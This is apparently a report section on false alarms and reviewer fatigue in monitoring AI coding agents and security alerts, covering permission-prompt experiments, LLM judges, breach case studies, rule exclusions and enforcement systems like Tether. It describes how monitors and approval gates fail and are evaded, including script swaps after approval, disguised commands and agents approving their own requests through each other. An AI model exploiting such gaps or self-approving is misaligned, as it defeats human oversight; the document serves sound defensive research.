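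The experiment is therefore decent evidence that false alarms slow reviewers down, but weak evidence that they make reviewers careless. Both groups reported similar effort and frustration. The sessions lasted only about an hour, so the effect of months of such work is unknown from this experiment. An 86% false-alarm share is also low for settings where attacks are rare. Layman and Roden point out that Sawyer and Hancock found their effect when 99% of the emails were harmless.

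### Anthropic's test of permission prompts

The largest experiment on people who supervise AI agents is one that Anthropic published in August 2026. Through a research vendor, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers to work in a test environment with an agent that asked for permission to run commands. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm. The testers knew they were being evaluated in a coding study, but not that the study was about their approvals.

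Anthropic also ran the same 1,053 commands past auto mode. The totals it published are enough to fill in the whole comparison.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 (89%) | 116 | 1,053 |

With this many testers, sampling error is small, and the true rate for similar people would be between about 12% and 16%. The testers were also a poor backup for the judge, catching only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed. Requiring approval from both would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%.

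Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed the same. This decline is consistent with alert fatigue. But fatigue within the session explains only a small part of the misses, because testers already missed about 83% at the start. If they had kept blocking 17% throughout, they would have blocked about 179 commands instead of 143.

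The decline could have other causes. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people rather than the same people early and late. Testers who clicked through prompts quickly may have reached 50 prompts sooner and been less careful from the start. Anthropic does not report how many testers were in each group or whether it randomized the position of the dangerous command.

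The setting was artificial, too. The testers had nothing of their own at risk, and a developer whose production database is at stake might read more closely. But people who know they are being evaluated may also take more care than usual. Anthropic was testing its own product to support a decision about that product, although the gap is too large for a modest bias in the design to reverse.

The study's most serious omission is the false-positive rate, since a gate that blocked every command would have scored 100% in this test. Suppose the testers refused 3% of harmless prompts, the same share that ordinary Claude Code users refuse of all prompts. A refusal would then multiply the odds that a command was dangerous by about 4.5 (13.6/3). A block by auto mode would multiply those odds by about 220 at the 0.4% false-positive rate Anthropic measured in March, but only by about 2.4 at the 37% rate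 independent researchers measured on ambiguous requests. People's false-positive rate on ambiguous requests is unknown. The study shows convincingly that auto mode stops far more plainly dangerous commands than people do, but not which is better at telling authorised from unauthorised administration.

Without harmless cases, the study also cannot show how the testers' thinking changed. They may have read the prompts less carefully and lost the ability to tell dangerous commands from safe ones, or they may still have noticed odd commands but become more willing to approve them. In the second case, they would also have refused fewer harmless commands as the session went on.

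### People also block harmless commands

A browser game offers some evidence on human false alarms. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) analysed about 409,000 decisions from more than 40,000 plays, in which players approved or denied an agent's commands under time pressure. The average player missed about a third of the threats. Players also blocked harmless commands, most often ones that resembled routine administration.

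| Harmless command | Blocked |
|---|---|
| Pointing a package installer at an internal server | 59% |
| Deleting a folder of build output | 45% |
| Stopping whatever program is using a network port | 43% |

These are the worst cases, not an average, but they suggest that people find privileged operations hard to judge for some of the same reasons LLM judges do. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking at most one in five safe commands.

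Players caught a far larger share of threats than Anthropic's testers did. That fits the research on rare targets, since about 34% of the game's commands were threats and each tester saw only one threat. The players also knew they were looking for attacks, which may matter as much as how common the threats were. Their miss rates rose towards the end of a game, but Wauters notes that the running clock, rather than fatigue, could have caused this.

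More information on the screen did not always help players spot threats. In the most frequently missed threat, a command with a familiar name ran a script that sent data to an outside server. The script's contents appeared in the history just above the prompt, yet 65% of players approved the command.

### What approval rates can show

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before starting work. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users approve prompts by reflex.

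The 97% approval rate proves little by itself. If 1 command in 10,000 is harmful, a reviewer who made no mistakes would still approve 99.99%. Users may just be approving harmless requests, as Anthropic partly acknowledges when it says most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

The 39% shows that users read some dialogs and are willing to say no. But plans give users more to disagree with than commands do. A user may reject a safe plan because it would take too long or change the wrong part of a program. The difference in rejection rates could measure attention only if plans and commands contained similar shares of unwanted content. The planted commands are much better evidence because the right answer was known.

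### Alarms from LLM judges

No published study appears to have measured how people's attention changes as false alarms from an LLM judge accumulate. The prompts in Anthropic's experiment were routine permission requests that no judge had marked as suspicious. Most research on LLM judges in security operations centers covers only what happens before an alert reaches a person.

*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, for example, tests a system of several LLM agents on 1,247 alerts, 18% of which came from attacks. The system catches 96.9% of the attack-related alerts and sends 18.4% of all alerts to analysts. With that share of attacks, about 95% of the alerts that analysts receive would be real, which should cause little fatigue. But the system also wrongly escalates about 1.2% of harmless alerts, so if only 1 alert in 10,000 were real, fewer than 1 in 100 of its escalations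 would be. That is about the rate at which Sawyer and Hancock's participants did worst.

LLM judges could tire reviewers differently than older detectors do, because a judge can explain its alarms in plain language. One of the main complaints from Alahmadi and colleagues' interviewees was that alarms lacked a usable reason. But a plausible reason for every false alarm could also make each one slower to dismiss, or lead reviewers to skip the reasons. In auto mode, most false alarms never reach a person because the agent tries another approach, so fatigue is more likely among people who review a monitor's flags or a SOC's alerts.

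An experiment could settle much of this. Researchers would randomly assign reviewers to judges with different precision, plant the same known attacks among the alarms, and record misses and needless escalations over several weeks. If one group caught 17% of the planted attacks and the other 5%, as Anthropic's testers did early and late in their sessions, about 105 planted attacks per group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference, assuming independent decisions.

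## How real attacks go unnoticed among false alarms

Suppose an intruder uses an administrator's stolen session to grant a billing role, and an LLM judge correctly flags the grant. The company stops the attack only if somebody opens the alarm, recognises it as real and acts on it. Overloaded reviewers may never reach the alarm, may close it together with dozens of similar ones, or may open it and mistake it for a false alarm they have seen before. The flag may also not raise an alarm, because someone silenced the rule after earlier false alarms.

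### Alarms that nobody opens

The number of hostile operations that a team finds is

found = hostile operations × recall × share of alarms examined × reviewers' accuracy

where accuracy is the share of real alarms that reviewers recognise once they open them. Suppose a team can check 100 alarms a day, picks them at random and never misjudges one. With 100,000 operations a day, 10 of them hostile, the result depends on the judge as follows.

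| Judge | Alarms a day | Share examined | Hostile operations found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% recall, 0.4% false-positive rate | 409 | 24% | 2.2 |
| 99% recall, 8.5% false-positive rate | 8,509 | 1.2% | 0.12 |

The second judge flags almost every hostile operation, but the team finds only about one every nine days. If reviewers also became tired and recognised only 70% of the real alarms they opened, the first judge's figure would fall from 2.2 to 1.5.

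When there are more alarms than checks, the formula simplifies to

found = number of checks × precision × reviewers' accuracy

Halving the first judge's false-positive rate would raise the number of real attacks found from 2.2 to 4.3, about as much as doubling the team would. Once the team can check every alarm, extra reviewers find no more attacks, and the judge's recall limits how many are found.

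An attack with several steps gives the team more chances to find it. Suppose the 10 hostile operations are two attacks of five steps each, and the steps are independent. The team then has a 71% chance of finding at least one step of a given attack with the first judge, and a 6% chance with the second.

Checking the alarms in order of arrival doesn't solve the problem. With 409 new alarms and 100 checks a day, the backlog grows by 309 a day, so the team wouldn't open an alarm from day 30 until about day 123. With the second judge, opening that alarm would take about seven years.

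These results assume that the team picks alarms at random, and they would change if the team ranked alarms by score. If 6 of the first judge's 9 real alarms were among its 100 highest-scoring alarms, the team would find those 6 by checking only those 100.

### Alarms closed in bulk

Reviewers who cannot open every alarm often deal with them in groups. Ndichu and colleagues write that analysts' ways of coping with a constant stream of poor alerts include blanket suppression rules, skimming by severity and over-reliance on severity scores. They warn that these habits create blind spots, citing interviews by Alahmadi and colleagues, so the evidence is what analysts reported rather than a count of missed attacks.

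Suppose 40 of a day's alarms have the description "administrator widened an access role", and an intruder caused one of them. A reviewer opens three at random, finds an approved change ticket for each, and closes all 40. A random sample of three has only a 7.5% chance (3/40) of including the intruder's alarm, and the reviewer would have to open 20 to have an even chance. A small sample can show what most of the alarms are like, but it will probably miss a single exception, and an intruder's role grant can look exactly like the legitimate ones.

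Analysts who skim alarms by severity miss any attack whose alarm has a low rating. Alarms with a high rating can also go unanswered, as happened in the breach at the US retailer Target.

### Target, 2013

In late 2013, attackers stole the details of about 40 million payment cards from Target, along with personal data on up to 70 million customers. Target's chief financial officer gave the company's account to a Senate committee in *Protecting Personal Consumer Information from Cyber Attacks and Data Breaches* (Mulligan, 2014). Target logged more than a billion events a day. Software narrowed these to a few hundred for the security operations center (SOC), whose staff opened dozens of cases daily. Some of the intruders' activity reached the SOC, and the staff evaluated it.

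*A "Kill Chain" Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), a report by the Senate Commerce Committee's majority staff, gives the sequence of events.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 November | The intruders enter Target's network |
| About 28 November | Antivirus software detects malicious behaviour on a server |
| 30 November | The attackers install malware for sending out stolen data, and a detection system from FireEye raises urgent alerts |
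| 2–3 December | Updated malware sets off more alerts, and data begins to leave the network |
| 12 December | The US Justice Department contacts Target |
| 15 December | Target confirms the breach and removes most of the malware |

The first FireEye alerts came about two days before data began leaving Target's network, so a prompt response might have prevented most of the theft. Target's spokeswoman, quoted in Dark Reading's *Target Ignored Data Breach Alarms*, said the team had decided that the activity it saw "did not warrant immediate follow up". By the company's account, people opened at least some of the real alarms. The loss came from their judgement, the last term in the formula, rather than from a shortage of checks.

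The reason for their judgment is less certain. The FireEye alert had the generic name "malware.binary", and the Senate staff suggest that Target's team may have taken it for a false positive if the system raised alarms often. The staff were conjecturing from press reports, and they give no figure for how often FireEye's system raised alarms or how often it was wrong. The attackers had also disguised their malware as a product of BMC Software, which makes tools for managing computer systems, so someone who looked at it quickly might have taken it for ordinary administration.

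FireEye's software could have deleted the malware automatically, but Target had not allowed it to. The Senate staff do not explain why. One possible reason is that, with automatic deletion on, a false alarm would delete a working program.

### 3CX, 2023

3CX makes phone and video-calling software that it says more than 600,000 companies use. In March 2023, attackers got malicious code into updates of its desktop application. Customers received the code from 3CX itself, as part of a program they already trusted.

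On 22 March, the security company SentinelOne (2023) began to see a spike in behavioral detections of the 3CX application. Its product quarantined the installers by default. According to ReversingLabs, another security company, 3CX customers began complaining on 3CX's support forums that security products were flagging the update, and for days they wondered whether the alerts were "false positives".

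3CX also doubted a genuine alert. According to ITPro's *Lazarus blamed for 3CX attack as byte-to-byte code match discovered*, chief executive Nick Galea said the company received a SentinelOne alert on 22 March and uploaded the file to VirusTotal, which scans files with many antivirus products. VirusTotal reported no malware, and even SentinelOne's own entry there showed the file as safe. 3CX repeated the check on 29 March and got the same result. Later that day, it learned that attackers had compromised the application. 3CX's *security incident update* says the company began investigating after a third party's report on 29 March.

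SC Media's *Impact of 3CX supply chain attack still examined as company admits gaps* reports Galea's explanation that 3CX did not act on the warning immediately because it received so many. This links the delay to the number of warnings more directly than anything known about Target, although it is one executive's account after the fact.

The clean VirusTotal result was much weaker evidence of a false alarm than it seemed. Harmless files usually pass the scan, but so does new malware that no antivirus product recognises yet. The likelihood ratio of a clean result is then close to 1, so it should hardly have changed the odds that the alert was real. SentinelOne's detections came from what the program did while running, which a file scan may not reveal. Repeating the scan a week later added little evidence because it had mostly the same limitation.

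Elastic Security Labs' *Elastic users protected from SUDDENICON’s supply chain attack* found that the malware also waited seven days after installation before contacting its operators, so some customers would have seen no alarm until a week after the update. Elastic told customers not to create exceptions for these alerts, which would have silenced the alarm without removing the malware.

The malware collected system information and browser-stored credentials, according to NCSC Ireland's *3CX Supply Chain Compromise*, a government alert. MITRE's *3CX Supply Chain Attack* (2025) describes later stages aimed at defence and cryptocurrency companies. However, 3CX said the malicious files had stayed dormant on the vast majority of machines.

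Neither incident involved an LLM judge. One could probably have given Target's staff a more useful description than "malware.binary". A better description might have helped less at 3CX, where people did check the alarm but used a test that could not show whether it was real.

### Exceptions that outlast their reasons

After enough false alarms, a team may change the rule that causes them. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) studies how often this happens and how long the changes last. Companies rarely publish their detection rules, because the rules reveal what the company cannot detect. The paper therefore uses SigmaHQ, a public collection of rules that security staff from many organisations contribute to.

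Each SigmaHQ rule is a pattern that software compares with log records one at a time, and an exclusion is an exception to that pattern. For example, one rule raises an alarm when an account deletes or disables important scheduled tasks in Windows. Upgrades of Microsoft's Defender antivirus set it off, so a maintainer added an exclusion for all machine accounts, which belong to computers rather than people. The rule now ignores anything a machine account does to those tasks.

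The data cover 4,204 rules from December 2016 to April 2026. Maintainers changed what 2,355 of these rules detect, in 8,234 revisions. For each revision, Dhananjeyan and Kumaran counted the exclusion conditions (E), the individual values listed in those conditions (V) and the conditions that select what the rule looks for (S). A revision narrows a rule if

(ΔE > 0, or ΔE = 0 and ΔV > 0) and ΔS ≤ 0

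where Δ is the change from one version to the next. The requirement on S leaves out revisions that extend a rule to new activity and add an exception to the new part. Counting individual values matters because 31% of the narrowing revisions only added an item, such as another program's name, to an existing list.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Revisions that added exclusions | 1,642 |
| Revisions that withdrew exclusions | 304 |
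| Rules that ended narrower than they began | 481 |
| Rules that ended wider | 37 |
| Exclusions still in force after one year | 89.9% |
| Exclusions still in force after three years | 86.7% |

Maintainers added exclusions 5.4 times as often as they removed them, and 13 rules ended up narrower for each one that ended up wider. The average number of exclusions per rule rose from less than 0.1 in the early years to about 0.57 in 2026. But most rules gained no exclusions, and all 1,642 additions were to just 524 rules.

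The survival figures account for exclusions too recent to have been followed for three years. About three quarters of all removals happened within a year. Exclusions lasted about as long on rules that were the only ones covering an attack technique as on rules that overlapped with others, which suggests that maintainers do not review the riskiest exclusions first. But only 71 exclusions were on rules without overlap, so a difference of several percentage points could have gone undetected.

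False alarms appear to be a common reason for the exclusions. Maintainers mentioned false positives, noise or legitimate activity in their notes for 30.9% of the narrowing revisions that could be matched to a single note, compared with 3.0% of revisions that neither narrowed nor relaxed a rule.

Dhananjeyan and Kumaran suggest that exclusions last because they stop the alarms that would prompt people to review the rule. The timing of the removals fits this explanation but does not prove it, since an exclusion may also last because the harmless program it covers is still in use.

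The measurements have some error. One of the two researchers labelled 120 revisions by hand without seeing the notes and could not decide on 27. Among the rest, the method was right about 83% of the revisions it called narrowing. The paper calls 86.7% a lower bound because the method can mistake the removal of another exclusion for the removal of the one it is following. The opposite error is also possible. If a rule gains one exclusion, then a second, and later loses the first, the count stays above its original level and the method records the first as still in force. This error is probably small, since few revisions reduced the number of exclusions.

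An exclusion creates a blind spot only if an attacker can match it. Of 5,336 excluded file names and locations, 64.1% could be matched by a program without special permissions, and another 33.0% require privileged access. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran would start a review with the 12.3% that are both broad and easy to match.

The study does not show that any exclusion has hidden an attack, because it observed no attackers and no company's live system. It cites earlier research in which attacks evaded nearly half of a set of widely used rules on a real company network, so gaps in rules can matter. A company that copies SigmaHQ's rules inherits their exclusions but can change them, and its own exceptions may build up faster or slower. Exceptions written into an LLM judge's instructions could accumulate in the same way, but the study offers no evidence on that because SigmaHQ's rules work without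 language models.

### Why administrators' tools get the exceptions

One SigmaHQ rule raises an alarm when a program loads a Windows component used to manage shadow copies, which are snapshots of a disk. Backup software does this routinely, and ransomware does it just before encrypting files. The rule has had 27 exclusions, of which 24 remain. The other three were replaced by differently written versions of much the same exception.

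In October 2022, a revision to the rule excluded every program in Windows' two standard program folders. According to a comment in the rule, users should replace these folders with the specific applications they run, such as backup software. The exclusion has not changed in three and a half years, and anyone who copies the rule without reading the comment also copies the exclusion.

Security teams tend to exempt administrators' tools from alerts because the tools do many of the things that detectors look for. These tools are also valuable to intruders because they often run with high permissions and reach many machines. A team that silences its largest sources of false alarms therefore tends to stop watching some of its most powerful accounts and programs.

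In the earlier example of 100,000 mixed tool calls, exempting every privileged operation would make the judge miss all 10 hostile calls, because they were all privileged operations. The results can still look like a great improvement, because false alarms would fall from 400 a day to 19.

Narrower exceptions can help an overloaded team, at least at first. Let g be the share of false alarms that an exception removes and e the share of real alarms that it removes. If the team still has more alarms than it can check, it finds more attacks when

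e < g

because precision then rises. Suppose an exception for a backup tool removes half of the 400 false alarms and 10% of the 9 real ones. The team's 100 random checks would then find 3.9 hostile operations a day instead of 2.2. If intruders later began using the backup tool and e rose to 60%, the team would find only 1.8.

The exception was reasonable when the team made it, but became harmful when attackers changed their behaviour. The team would see little sign of this in the alarm figures, because the additional missed attacks raise no alarms. For a team that can check every alarm, by contrast, an exception that removes any real alarms causes missed attacks from the start and saves only time. An adversary may also cause false alarms on purpose, to use up reviewers' time or encourage them to silence a rule.

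### Allow rules and disabled prompts

Developers who use coding agents silence permission prompts in a similar way, by adding allow rules that let matching commands run without approval. Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, about 5% of active command-line users of Claude Code allowed every shell command. Another 43% had rules such as one that allows everything run through Python, which is nearly as broad because a Python program can run other commands. The share of users with shell rules was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks.

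According to Anthropic, 62% of users had at some point either turned prompts off altogether or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts off. In those sessions, no one examines the commands unless the user changes the setting. If dangerous commands were spread evenly across sessions and nobody changed the setting, a perfect reviewer could stop at most 75% of them.

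The comparison with SigmaHQ is limited because permission prompts are routine requests, not alarms about suspicious activity, and Anthropic's figures don't show why users avoid them. Someone whose agent runs on a disposable machine with nothing valuable on it may sensibly turn them off. At least one company did blame fatigue. Anthropic says that Gusto, a payroll software company, adopted auto mode because constant prompts were pushing its engineers toward bypassing permission checks entirely.

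Auto mode removes much of this incentive. But the broad allow rules it suspends stay in the user's settings and apply again when the user switches to another mode. A false alarm could therefore weaken later checks if an administrator leaves auto mode to run a permitted command that the judge blocked, then forgets to switch back. A rule that allows all Python commands would then let the agent run any Python program without review by the judge or a person.

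## Ways to reduce false alarms and what each costs

Silencing a rule or switching off prompts stops false alarms, but it also removes the check. A company that wants to keep the check can give the judge evidence that a command was authorised, replace some of the judge's decisions with fixed rules, improve how alarms are ranked, or have another model investigate them before a person does. Recalibrating the judge's scores makes it easier to choose a threshold, but adds no evidence about who authorised a command.

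### Supplying evidence of permission

In the earlier example, a judge that flags role grants only when they lack a matching change ticket catches 98% of hostile grants and flags 5% of harmless ones. It would flag more harmless grants if a fault hid one ticket in five from it. If intruders learned to open matching tickets for 60% of their grants, the judge would catch fewer hostile ones.

| Ticket system | Harmless grants flagged | Hostile grants caught |
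|---|---|---|
| Works as assumed | 5% | 98% |
| Hides one ticket in five | 24% | 98% |
| Accepts intruders' tickets | 5% | 40% |

The fault makes false alarms almost five times as common, and administrators will complain about it the same day. The forged tickets do more harm but attract less attention, because hostile grants are so rare that the number of alarms hardly changes. The company would probably discover the weakness only by trying to forge a ticket itself.

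An intruder in an administrator's session can open a ticket if the administrator can, so the approval has to come from someone else's account. AI agents can weaken this protection. According to an industry analysis cited by Jing, agents can approve their own requests, which people cannot do, by routing them through each other. A ticket approved this way is weak evidence that the request is legitimate.

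Access roles are harder to forge but are weaker evidence. A judge that checks them would catch a contractor who tries to change the billing system, but an intruder using an administrator's stolen session has the administrator's role too. If someone changes teams and nobody updates the record, the judge also blocks their new work and still allows their old work.

A list of trusted destinations stops the judge from flagging every upload to the company's own storage. The list has to be narrower than the storage provider's whole domain, because an intruder can open an account with the same provider. An LLM judge may also apply the list unreliably. When Sistla and colleagues gave auto mode their written policy, it sometimes allowed requests to destinations not on the list.

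Permissions can also expire. Jing reports that a draft framework from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, proposes giving an agent permissions only when it needs them, for a declared purpose and a limited time. If an administrator needs billing access for two hours a week, limiting the grant to those hours makes it usable for about 1% of the week. An attacker who takes over the session at a random moment will usually find no billing access, but can wait for it. The drawback is that when legitimate work overruns, the system will refuse the administrator's next billing command even though nobody objects to it.

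#### Access programmes for security professionals

Professional security testers also set off the safeguards in AI companies' models. Anthropic and OpenAI both respond by vetting these users. Anthropic promises "fewer interruptions" in advanced security work to professionals verified through its Cyber Verification Program, which has had three access tiers since October 2026. Applicants give details of themselves and their organisation, describe their work and attest to the security controls their tier requires. Individual applicants can get only the Defense tier. An earlier version of Anthropic's rules also required data retention, so an organisation whose contract ruled out retention had to set up a separate workspace.

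OpenAI's equivalent, Daybreak Access, has tiers called Blue and Red. Its checks on individuals cover identity verification and hardware security keys. OpenAI advises approved users who have problems to check that they are working in the approved organisation and the intended project, so a vetted tester who opens the wrong project can presumably still be blocked.

Vetting confirms a person's identity and line of work, but not that the owner of a particular network agreed to a test, so a verified tester can still exceed a client's instructions. A verified account is also more valuable to a thief than an ordinary one, which is a good reason to require hardware keys.

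### Deciding by rule

Tether, the policy engine that Sistla and colleagues built, judges a command by what it does rather than how it reads. It runs the command on a disposable copy of the file system and holds outgoing network requests in a proxy. It also records system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system to open a file, write to it or contact another machine. It translates these calls into a list of simpler actions, such as copying or uploading a file, and compares the actions with a written policy. If the policy permits them, Tether applies the changes to the real machine and releases the network requests. Otherwise it discards both.

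Tether also tracks where sensitive data has gone. Each file has a label, which can be Public, Internal, Sensitive or Secret in rising order. In simplified form,

label of a copy = the higher of the original's label and the destination folder's label

label of the agent = the higher of its present label and the label of any file it reads

In the paper's example, an agent uploads a status report to an outside site. It then copies the company's server inventory, which is Sensitive, over the report and runs the identical upload command again. Tether allows the first upload and blocks the second. An LLM judge could in principle do the same using the history, but it would have to follow the data through every intermediate file. Neither Tether nor an LLM judge could distinguish the two Lopez role grants, because they have the same text and the same effects.

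Sistla and colleagues wrote the policy in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs, and proved seven properties of it. One is that the policy denies every attempt to gain administrator rights after an agent has read sensitive data. This protects the data, but it would also stop an agent that reads a sensitive configuration file and then needs those rights to repair it. The proofs don't cover Tether's interpretation of system calls, which Sistla and colleagues tested by having another agent try to evade it in ten tasks. The agent succeeded 40% of the time against an early version, which did not account for hard links (extra names for the same file), among other things, and never against the third version.

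#### What Tether caught and what it blocked

On the recorded runs that Tether could fully follow, it blocked all 344 attacks and 74 of 1,590 harmless runs, or 4.7%. Its false-positive rate was 2.3% for system administration and 5.0% for software work, whereas auto mode's was higher for administration. A block by Tether multiplied the odds that an administration run was an attack by about 44, compared with about 6 for auto mode with the same policy. For software runs, the multiplier was about 20 for Tether and 59 for auto mode. If 1 in 1,000 administration runs were an attack, about 1 in 24 of Tether's blocks would be correct, compared with 1 in 180 of auto mode's. Most of Tether's blocks would still be false, as Sistla and colleagues acknowledge.

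Sistla and colleagues defend 57 of the 74 false alarms as correct blocks: 50 came from the unrequested edits to protected files, and 7 from the agent contacting an outside machine that the task had not declared. In the other 17 runs, a command such as a text search across the whole disk opened secret files. Tether cannot detect whether the command used their contents, so it treats the agent as having read them and blocks the actions that follow. Counting only these 17 would give a false-positive rate of about 1%. Administrators often run such searches, so the problem would probably recur in real use.

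The perfect recall applies only to attacks that leave a trace in the data flows or file changes Tether models, which excludes cases where an agent plants a flaw in code it is allowed to edit. Among the other runs the researchers could replay, 28.2% of those in administration and 22.1% of those in software work required someone to understand the content.

Many of the remaining exclusions involved background processes or databases. A stricter policy that forbids both would let Tether intercept another 36.3% and 71.5% of these runs. But it would also stop the agent from rotating the billing password, which requires connecting to the database. Sistla and colleagues suggest that Tether could ask the user in some cases instead of blocking, which would bring back the permission prompts.

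Writing the policy also takes work. It has 24 rules and many lists of exceptions, and each task needs its own labels and permitted destinations. Sistla and colleagues compare this with SELinux, an access-control system for Linux whose practical policies took about five years to develop. They used a language model to help draft and revise their policy. They also tuned it on the benchmark runs, so Tether's results, like auto mode's, may be better than a company would get on new work. Tracing every system call slowed their experiments considerably.

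#### Typed requests and single-use approvals

Jing's enforcement system limits how an agent can make requests. An agent can submit a typed request, which names one operation from a fixed list and gives the full path of each file, so the gate does not have to interpret a shell command. The gate allows the request, denies it or asks a person, and denies it if the person doesn't reply. A separate program carries out approved requests, and an auditor reviews the log.

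Each approval covers the exact contents of the script that will run and can be used only once. Jing added both conditions after attacks on earlier versions succeeded. When an approval covered only the description of a task, an agent could get a harmless script approved and then swap in another. Two of seven such swaps deleted a test file that the system should have protected. When approvals were reusable, the system blocked 77.8% of attempts to reuse one, and making them single-use raised this to 100%.

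In a benchmark of 313 cases, the full system denied 6 of 54 harmless tasks (11.1%). The sample is small, so the true rate could be anywhere from 5% to 22%. The gate itself denied none of them. All six denials came from the sandbox around it, mainly because the gate permitted work in a temporary folder where the sandbox did not allow writing. A company could remove this kind of false alarm by having the gate and the sandbox allow writing in the same folders, without changing how strict the gate is.

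The sandbox also provided much of the security. Of 117 attacks that disguised a forbidden command, 98.3% succeeded without controls, 30.8% with the gate and approvals, and 7.7% with the sandbox added. These figures come from a model of the sandbox's behaviour and assume that the agent approves its own request whenever the gate asks for confirmation. On the real sandbox, 5 of 66 attacks had an effect, a similar rate, but they were not the five that the model predicted. One deleted a file on another disk, where the sandbox didn't control deletions.

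For comparison, Jing told language models to require approval for anything dangerous and tested them on a sample of the same benchmark. Claude Opus 5 held up 1 of 30 harmless tasks but let through 53 of 59 disguised attacks. Fixed rules raised more false alarms here but stopped far more attacks, although the samples differ. Bugs can also make a rule-based system look stricter than it is. One programming error made two kinds of request fail every time, and the system recorded those failures as denials.

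### Ranking and grouping alarms

Risk-based alerting changes which alarms people see first without changing the detector. In the version popular among users of Splunk, a system for collecting and searching logs, each alert adds to the risk score of a user or machine. An analyst gets a case when the total passes a threshold, or when several kinds of alert occur together. A crashing PDF reader, a new user account and heavy outgoing traffic might each be harmless, but all three on one machine within a day could mean that malware is stealing data.

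Companies have reported large gains from this. In one SOC, the share of alarms that were real rose from 7% to 33%. Uetz and colleagues consider such reports anecdotal and ran the first systematic test. They scored individual alerts instead of users or machines, because an analyst who sees a high score for a machine still has to read its alerts to find out why.

Their score is a weighted average of five numbers between 0 and 1. With the average of the weights that worked best on each set of alerts, it is

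score = 0.12 × severity + 0.24 × accumulation + 0.44 × variety + 0.10 × rarity + 0.10 × irregular timing

Accumulation measures how many alerts the same machine sets off within about a minute, and variety measures how many kinds it sets off within about an hour. A backup program that sets off the same alert repeatedly on a fixed schedule might get 0.5, 0.9, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, for an overall score of 0.38. An intruder who sets off fewer alerts, but of several unusual kinds, might get 0.5, 0.5, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, for an overall score of 0.73.

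Uetz and colleagues tested the method on each of their eight sets of alerts, using weights from the other seven. The only real network consisted of 44 servers at a software company, where they staged an attack during a week of ordinary work. The results were strong on the two sets in which attacks made up the smallest share of alerts.

| | Simulated company A | Simulated company B |
|---|---|---|
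| Alerts | 9,186 | 1,819 |
| Attack alerts | 44 | 51 |
| Attack alerts in the top 10%, combined score | 43 | 50 |
| Attack alerts in the top 10%, severity alone | 28.6 | 7.7 |

Ranking alerts reduces the work of reviewing them, but an analyst at company A who reviewed the top 10% would still open about 20 false alerts for each true one.

#### What ranking adds to the example

The table shows how many of the day's 10 hostile operations a team would find with 100 checks, using the judges that wrongly flag 0.4% and 8.5% of harmless operations. The calculation assumes that the scores of real and false alarms follow bell curves of equal width, spaced to match the average ranking quality that Uetz and colleagues measured (92% for the combined score and 72% for severity).

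| Order in which the team checks alarms | Found, 0.4% judge | Found, 8.5% judge |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.2 | 0.12 |
| By severity | 4.9 | 0.7 |
| By combined score | 8.0 | 3.8 |

With the 0.4% judge, the combined score would bring the team close to the maximum of 9 without more staff or a better judge. With the 8.5% judge, it would improve results about thirtyfold, but the team would still leave most of the attacks unopened. Real results could be worse, because an LLM judge's alarms may be harder to rank than the alerts in these tests. An intruder who makes only one role grant would also give the score no accumulation or variety to measure.

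Ranking has two other drawbacks. The best results used alerts from both before and after the one being scored, which means waiting about half an hour. Using only earlier alerts lowered the average ranking quality from 92% to 75%. Attackers can also spread their steps out so that no two fall within the same hour, although a single step often sets off several rules at once. But the method takes little computation, and one processor core handled about 413 alerts a second. Low-ranked alarms also stay in the queue, whereas an exclusion prevents them from appearing.

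More elaborate systems link alerts into a graph of a whole attack. According to *ProvAgent* (2026), such graphs still miss a lot and contain many false positives, so people must investigate them by hand. Ndichu and colleagues reviewed 87 core studies of alert screening and found that very few had tested a system in a working SOC. They also found that studies of linking alerts relied overwhelmingly on public benchmarks or simulations.

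### Having another model investigate

An investigating agent starts from an alarm, searches the logs, then closes the alarm or passes it to a person. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* compared five common ways of organising this work, all using GPT-4.1 on the same 1,247 alerts. They cleared most false alarms but also dismissed between 40.4% and 70.2% of the 225 attack alerts.

The best approach was also the simplest. It made up to three searches and then decided. It wrongly escalated only about one of the 1,022 harmless alerts, but it also wrongly closed 91 real ones.

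The search records suggest this happened because the agents often took an empty result as a sign that the activity was harmless. One method dismissed 98.6% of attacks when none of its searches found anything, compared with 30.3% when at least one did. An empty result may only mean that the agent searched for the wrong thing.

Telling a model to review its own conclusion made its decisions less accurate. One form of self-review corrected 16 decisions but made 79 correct ones wrong. It mostly turned dismissals into escalations, and false alarms rose from 8 to 65. Another form corrected 25 decisions but made 132 correct ones wrong, turning many correct escalations into dismissals.

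The paper's own system, AIDA, divides the work among several copies of the model. One gathers evidence and proposes a verdict. Another receives the evidence but not the first copy's reasoning, and checks for contradictions and gaps. A third makes the final decision, and may close an alert only if there is evidence of a harmless cause or the search was thorough enough. AIDA correctly closed 1,010 of the 1,022 harmless alerts and wrongly closed 7 of the 225 attacks.

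Most of the improvement seems to come from better searching. On a subset of 300 alerts, the copy that gathers evidence did nearly as well alone, raising 5 false alarms and catching 50 of 54 attacks. Adding the other two roles cut false alarms to 1 but caught no more attacks and used more than five times as much text.

The test was also easier than it appears from the scores. Of the 225 attack alerts, 220 came from two rules about web-server errors, and no harmless alert in the sample came from either rule. Escalating everything from those two rules would have caught 97.8% of the attack alerts with no false alarms, which is better than AIDA did. Only two alerts concerned someone gaining higher privileges, and AIDA missed one of them. On a second simulated network, AIDA caught 19 of 20 attack alerts with 2 false alarms. Neither test provides much evidence about how it would handle role grants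 or password rotations.

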